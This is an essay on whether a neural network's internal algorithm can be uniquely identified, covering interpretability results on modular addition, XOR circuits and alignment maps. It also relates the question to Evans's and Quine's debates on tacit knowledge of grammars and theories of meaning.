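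### Whether there are really two algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed this distinction in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They describe the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each value of *k* narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on its circle, and a few such groups have only the right answer in common. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of *p*.

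Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the inputs to all neurons that share a value of *k* in the original trained networks. In a true Clock, these inputs should form a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock doesn't occur naturally in practice.

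This is good evidence that the label "Clock" was at least partly wrong. But the original tests still gave very different results for the two networks, so the networks must differ. Whether they use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. Both networks match a reference that describes the algorithm only as "narrow down the answer on several circles and combine the results", but one of them may not match if the reference also specifies how the network combines *a* and *b* on a circle.

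### Many explanations for one small network

The networks described so far each seemed to have one best description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests guarantee this. They trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and check each one. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

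The researchers tried two strategies. The first was to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs when everything else is removed, and then interpret each of its neurons as a logic gate such as "and" or "or". An interpretation fits if the gates always agree with the neurons' values. The second strategy was to start with an algorithm and look for groups of neurons that hold its intermediate values. Here a fit requires perfect interchange intervention accuracy, meaning every swap succeeds.

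Both strategies found far too many explanations. The first found 85 circuits with no errors, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543. The researchers used the second to test two of the 56 formulas for XOR that such a network might implement. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its value is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if we count both 1 and 2 as true, but "and" if we count only 2 as true. The rest of the circuit rules out some interpretations, but often leaves more than one.

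The totals overstate the problem for anyone who only wants to know which reasoning tree a model follows, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and a network may hold a value in more than one place. The more important result is that two different algorithms passed every swap.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. That makes sense, because XOR has only four possible inputs and so puts few constraints on an explanation.

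Some evidence suggests that language models have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits that compute the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. A large network contains so many possible circuits that some with little overlap must produce almost the same final vector, and a small difference in that vector usually doesn't change the answer. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether the different circuits it found were interchangeable, and they weren't. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a language model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

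### Maps that do the work themselves

Méloux and colleagues enumerated their explanations without training anything to find them. Distributed alignment search instead learns a rotation, which is one kind of alignment map. The proof by Sutter and colleagues that more flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network allows any reversible map and has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
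- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has some setting that produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends largely on the second condition. If a vector identifies the input, the map can calculate any intermediate value from it, even one that the network never computes. After a swap, the map can produce a vector that makes the network give the predicted answer, and the algorithm then fits because the map carries it out.

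Learned maps can do something similar in practice, even when the last condition fails. One test uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues aligned an algorithm for this task with Pythia models of 31 and 70 million parameters, though neither model can do the task. In a 410-million-parameter model, a flexible map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

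The theorem doesn't guarantee that a researcher can learn such a map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. When the training and test sentences used different names, the fit was poor. One algorithm for a simpler task also stayed at about 50% with every kind of map tested. The paper attributes this to the limited size of the flexible map.

### Four replies

One reply is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones. In the 410-million-parameter model, the fit of linear maps followed the model's accuracy much more closely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* adds that, as of 2025, nobody had found a pretrained large language model that uses a nonlinear representation for a causal variable. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only if there is reason to think the model stores the relevant values linearly.

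Even linear maps can mislead. In an example from *Parasite Features* (2026), one made a subject's gender seem to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Restricting the maps to linear ones also doesn't solve the problem raised by Méloux and colleagues, who found several fitting algorithms without a learned map. I still think a linear map is the best default, especially if the researcher also tests it on names or numbers that weren't used to fit it.

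We could also require an explanation to meet several criteria at once. Méloux and colleagues suggest that it should account for both the parts of the network it includes and the parts it leaves out. They argue that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require the steps of an explanation to match the network's internal values at every layer, and they argue that only one ideal explanation of a network does this. That may be true at that level of detail, but a reasoning tree leaves most of the detail out, so several trees could still be fair summaries of the same network.

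A more relaxed reply is that an explanation only has to help us predict and control the model. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, if we can use either of two trees to find which internal value to change to get a certain answer, both are good enough for that purpose. This reply is weaker if we want to predict the model's behavior on new inputs, where the two trees may give different predictions.

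The last reply is to compare networks without naming their algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) say that a network implements an interpretation if the interpretation describes it correctly. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from a sample. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Then they check whether a network's internal vectors are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of vectors are closer if a linear formula converts one into the other with less error. If the two networks share an interpretation, the network's own variant should be closer about half the time.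 Their score, congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if the variant is always closer. If the variant is closer 90% of the time, congruity is 0.2.

The researchers calibrated the method on a task with known answers, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four that sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence and two that detect duplicates by counting. They turned each procedure into a transformer and made 100 variants of it, giving 600 models with at least 96% accuracy. Congruity was high between models that used the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflects how similar two procedures are.

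On the task with Juana and Kristi, average congruity was 0.73 within one family of language models and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two families, GPT-2 and Pythia. This was expected, because earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. The result is weaker evidence than the calibration test, because models in the same family have similar designs and training, which could make their vectors similar even if their procedures differed. Using the method also requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter, which depends on a circuit that may not be unique.

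Still, it suggests a useful test for reasoning trees. A researcher could build transformers that carry out the reference tree and its rivals, then check which one the trained model resembles most. The researcher wouldn't have to find each intermediate value in the model, but the test wouldn't help if the model fit two of the trees equally well.

### When a researcher can reject the reference tree

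Non-uniqueness doesn't mean that every tree fits every network. XOR has at least two trees. One computes "X or Y" and "X and Y", and is true if the first holds without the second. The other computes "X and not Y" and "Y and not X", and is true if either holds. Here are two networks I made up, each with two hidden neurons that output 0 instead of any negative value:

| X, Y | First network: X + Y, X + Y − 1 | Second network: X − Y, Y − X |
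| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The first network outputs its first hidden value minus twice its second, and the second network outputs the sum of its two hidden values. Both compute XOR. The first network has the same hidden values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no map, however flexible, can recover "X and not Y" from them. The network therefore doesn't follow a reference tree that uses that value. The second network doesn't follow the tree with "X or Y", because its hidden values are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The theorem by Sutter and colleagues doesn't apply to either network, since their hidden layers don't uniquely identify the input.

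Larger networks usually keep more information, which makes a tree harder to rule out. The reference tree and a rival may both fit, so finding that the rival fits is not enough to reject the reference tree. The researcher also has to look for the reference tree's intermediate values, using the same kind of map and the same inputs, and show that the swaps fail. Even then, the swaps may have failed only because the map was too simple.

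Rejecting the reference tree also doesn't show that the model reasons badly. A Pizza network would fail a test for the Clock and still get all 3,481 sums right. If two trees predict the same result for every swap and every input, no further test of this kind can distinguish them. Philosophers of language are familiar with the question of whether there is then anything left to discover.

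## Evidence that a speaker uses one of two equivalent theories

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), W. V. Quine asked what could show that a speaker uses one grammar rather than another when both allow exactly the same sentences. Gareth Evans gave an answer for theories of meaning in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). Two theories can give every sentence the same meaning but differ on which of the speaker's abilities have a common cause. Abilities with a common cause should appear and disappear together, and we can observe whether they do.

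### Fitting and guiding

Quine imagines two Danish schools where boys learn English. One teaches an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and the other teaches a simpler one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Quine supposes that the grammars are extensionally equivalent, which means they define the same infinite set of sentences. The boys all end up speaking alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, in that they describe it correctly, but each guides only the boys who learned it. For Quine, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it, so neither grammar guides native English speakers, although both fit their speech.

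Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers follow one particular set of rules without being able to state it, and that linguists should try to find that set. Quine doesn't rule this out, but he asks what the evidence would be. A falling stone obeys the law of falling bodies only in the sense that the law fits its motion, and speech that fits one grammar also fits every equivalent grammar. Evidence for one of them would have to come from observable behaviour other than which sentences the speaker accepts. He suggests looking at which inferences or transformations of sentences the speaker makes.

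One of his examples has the same form as the problem of adding three numbers. One grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is real doesn't help, because we don't yet know what would make one more real than the other.

### A language with a hundred sentences

Evans was replying to a paper by Crispin Wright, who had raised a similar challenge about theories of meaning. Evans's example is a tiny language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. "Fa" means that John is bald, and "Gb" means that Harry is happy.

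The first theory, T1, has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. The axiom for "Fa" is that it is true if and only if John is bald. The second theory, T2, has 21 axioms:

- Ten give the person each name denotes. For example, a denotes John.
- Ten give the condition for each predicate. For example, an object satisfies F if and only if it is bald.
- One covers the combination. A sentence joining a name and a predicate is true if and only if the object the name denotes satisfies the predicate.

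The axioms for a and F, together with the rule for combining them, imply that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, which T1 has as an axiom. The same is true of the other 99 sentences, so the speaker's judgements about what the sentences mean can't favour either theory.

Nobody could learn the sentences of an infinite language one at a time, and that alone would rule out a theory like T1. But a speaker could have memorized all 100 sentences of Evans's language. He chose a finite language partly to show that there can be other evidence of structure.

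His proposal is about what causes the speaker's judgements. Suppose a speaker tacitly knows the condition for a predicate and hears that predicate joined to the name *a*. The speaker tacitly knows that *a* denotes John if they are then disposed to judge that the sentence is true if and only if John meets that condition. Tacit knowledge of a predicate is defined in the same way, in terms of names, so the speaker always uses the two kinds of disposition together.

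But someone who had memorized all 100 sentences would make the same judgements. Evans therefore requires a single internal state that helps cause the speaker's response to all ten sentences containing a. Under this definition, a speaker who tacitly knows T1 has 100 separate states, one per sentence, while a speaker who tacitly knows T2 has 20, one per word. Understanding a sentence involves two of these 20 states, and each state is involved in understanding ten sentences.

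### Learning and losing a name

We can arrange the sentences in a grid, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. If a speaker who uses T2 forgets whom a denotes, they should stop understanding all ten sentences in the row for a at once, including "Fa" and "Ga", but still understand the other 90. If they also forget what F means, they should stop understanding nine more sentences, for a total of 19, because "Fa" was already lost.

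T1 gives no reason to expect this pattern. A speaker with 100 separate states could lose any ten of them. If every set of ten is equally likely, the chance that the lost states make up a complete row or column is about 1 in 870 billion.

Evans also describes a test of how speakers learn. Suppose a speaker understands every sentence made from the names a to e and the predicates F to J. The speaker then hears "Ff" and "Gf", which contain a new name, f, in circumstances that make their meaning clear. A speaker who uses T2 can learn from these two sentences whom f denotes, and should then understand "Hf", "If" and "Jf" without having heard them. Sentences with other unfamiliar words should remain unintelligible. A speaker who uses T1 has no reason to understand any new sentence beyond the two they heard.

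A third kind of evidence is how speakers perceive sentences. T2 requires the speaker to hear "Fa" as containing the name a, and psychologists have tests for the structure that listeners perceive in speech.

Evans claims that such evidence would make T1 extremely implausible, but not that it would refute the theory. A defender could always add assumptions to explain why understanding spread to "Hf" and not to some unrelated sentence. Evans thinks the decisive test would be a causal explanation of comprehension, presumably based on neurophysiology, which would show whether understanding the ten sentences containing "a" depends on a shared state.

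### When a shared cause isn't enough

The philosopher Martin Davies found a case in which a speaker passes the test for loss without using T2. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes a speaker who represents T1 internally and stores the 100 results in a 10 × 10 grid of memory cells. Two types of nutrient keep the cells working. If a supply fails, the speaker can lose all the cells it feeds at once, in the same pattern as someone who has forgotten a name or a predicate. But the supply does not depend on what the cells contain, so its failure would have the same effect if they held telephone numbers.

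Davies therefore adds a test of revision. Suppose both speakers learn that a denotes Bill, not John. A speaker who uses T2 can correct one axiom, which changes how they interpret all ten sentences containing a. The speaker with the memory grid has to rewrite ten cells, and the nutrients don't reduce that number.

Revision also helps with a gap in Evans's account. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, notices that Evans counts 20 states for a theory with 21 axioms. None of these states corresponds to the rule for combining a name with a predicate. The 20 states fit a third theory, T3, at least as well. T3 builds the combination rule into each predicate's axiom instead of stating it separately. Its axiom for F is that a sentence joining a name to F is true if and only if the object the name denotes is bald.

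Forgetting a name or a predicate has the same effect under T2 and T3, so we have to change how the words combine. For example, suppose the speakers adopt a convention that every sentence is about the past, so that "Fa" means that John was bald.

| Event | T1 (100 axioms) | T2 (21 axioms) | T3 (20 axioms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker forgets whom a denotes | No reason for a shared loss | Ten sentences lost together | Ten sentences lost together |
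| Speaker hears f with two known predicates | Understands those two sentences | Understands f with every known predicate | Understands f with every known predicate |
| Speaker learns that sentences are about the past | Revises sentences one at a time | Revises one rule and all 100 change | Revises predicates one at a time, ten sentences each |

A speaker who applies the new convention to F but not yet to G is more likely to be using T3 than T2. The evidence isn't conclusive, since someone using T3 might notice the pattern and revise all ten predicates at once.

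*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the objection that there may be another nutrient case for revision, in which a mechanism that doesn't use the stored information happens to change the right sentences together. I think such a case would be much harder to construct. To replace John with Bill throughout the row, the mechanism has to change "John is bald" to "Bill is bald" and "John is happy" to "Bill is happy". It must therefore separate the name's contribution from the predicate's, which is most of what T2 requires. Cutting off nutrients doesn't require this separation.

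### Structure without meaning

Wright agrees that the patterns Evans describes would be significant, but he asks why they should favour T2. We could keep T1 and add that a single brain state helps cause the speaker's understanding of every sentence containing a. This would explain why the speaker loses the ability to understand all ten sentences together, and it would not require an axiom about what a denotes. The evidence would then show that the speaker's abilities have a certain causal structure, but not that the structure has anything to do with meaning.

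According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Alexander Miller replies that a theory is a theory of meaning if we judge it by whether it yields the right meanings, whatever its axioms are about. A more direct reply appeals to revision. If the speaker learns that a denotes Bill, T2 predicts the new meaning of each of the ten sentences, while T1 with a shared state predicts at most that they will change together. To predict the new meanings, T1's defender would have to add that the shared state determines which person the sentences are about, which is very close to the axiom Wright wanted to do without.

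The objection does show that common failures are better evidence for the shape of a tree than for what its nodes compute. The model that added without carrying, for example, had a tree of the right shape.

Wright also thinks Evans is wrong to let neurophysiology decide, because we would choose between accounts of the brain partly by whether they explained what speakers learn and lose together. The behavioural evidence therefore comes first. He adds that it isn't clear when two brain states count as the same. Researchers can record every internal value of a network, but they have a similar problem, because a network may spread one intermediate result over many values.

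Evans and Wright do agree that tacit knowledge of an axiom isn't an ordinary belief. Evans compares it to the state of a rat that avoids a food because the food once made it sick. A person who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it, keep it away from a friend or serve it to an enemy, but the rat only avoids it. Similarly, a speaker can use tacit knowledge of what *a* denotes only to speak and understand the language. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that it isn't knowledge at all. We can accept that and still ask which theory matches the causes of the speaker's judgements.

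### When two procedures count as the same

Comparing T2 with T3 raises the question of how different two procedures must be to count as two. Computer scientists ask this about algorithms, since the same algorithm can appear in many programs. In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich (2009) argue that no single equivalence relation correctly groups programs by algorithm. This is an objection to the seemingly natural definition of an algorithm as a class of equivalent programs.

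An equivalence relation has to be transitive, so if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. This causes trouble when small differences add up. Suppose a speaker uses T2 but memorizes the meaning of "Fa" instead of deriving it. This seems too small a change to make it a different procedure. Now suppose the speaker memorizes a second sentence, then a third. After 100 such changes, the speaker looks up every sentence and no longer uses the axioms for words. If each change leaves the procedure the same, then T1 and T2 are the same procedure, which is clearly wrong. A cutoff at, say, 50 memorized sentences would be arbitrary, because nothing about the procedures makes 50 a better cutoff than 49.

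Whether two theories count as the same may depend on the purpose of the comparison. A doctor who wants to predict which sentences a patient will lose along with a name can treat T2 and T3 as the same. But a teacher who wants to know whether pupils will apply a new past-tense convention to every predicate after seeing it with one needs to distinguish them.

Some choices are still better than others. Once we have chosen a purpose, it is a matter of fact whether the speaker loses ten sentences together or revises all 100 at once. But a verdict that a model uses "the same procedure" as the reference is incomplete until we say which differences we are ignoring.

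### The same test on a network

For a network, the test is whether problems that share an intermediate result in the proposed tree fail and improve together. Take the expressions (a + b) × (c + d), where each letter is a digit from 0 to 9. If a network adds the brackets first and loses its ability to use a first sum of 12, it should fail on all 700 expressions whose first bracket is 7 + 5, 6 + 6 or one of the other five ordered pairs with that sum. If it multiplies out the brackets instead, losing the value 28 for the product ac should affect the 200 expressions in which a and c are 4 and 7 in either order. Learning should follow the same groups, so a network that adds first and learns to use a sum of 12 from examples with 7 + 5 should also improve on 6 + 6. Problems could also fail together because they rely on shared parts of the network that have nothing to do with the sum, as in Davies's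 memory grid, so the researcher should also change the value by activation patching. If the network adds first, replacing 12 with 13 should change the answer to 13 × (c + d) in all 700 expressions.
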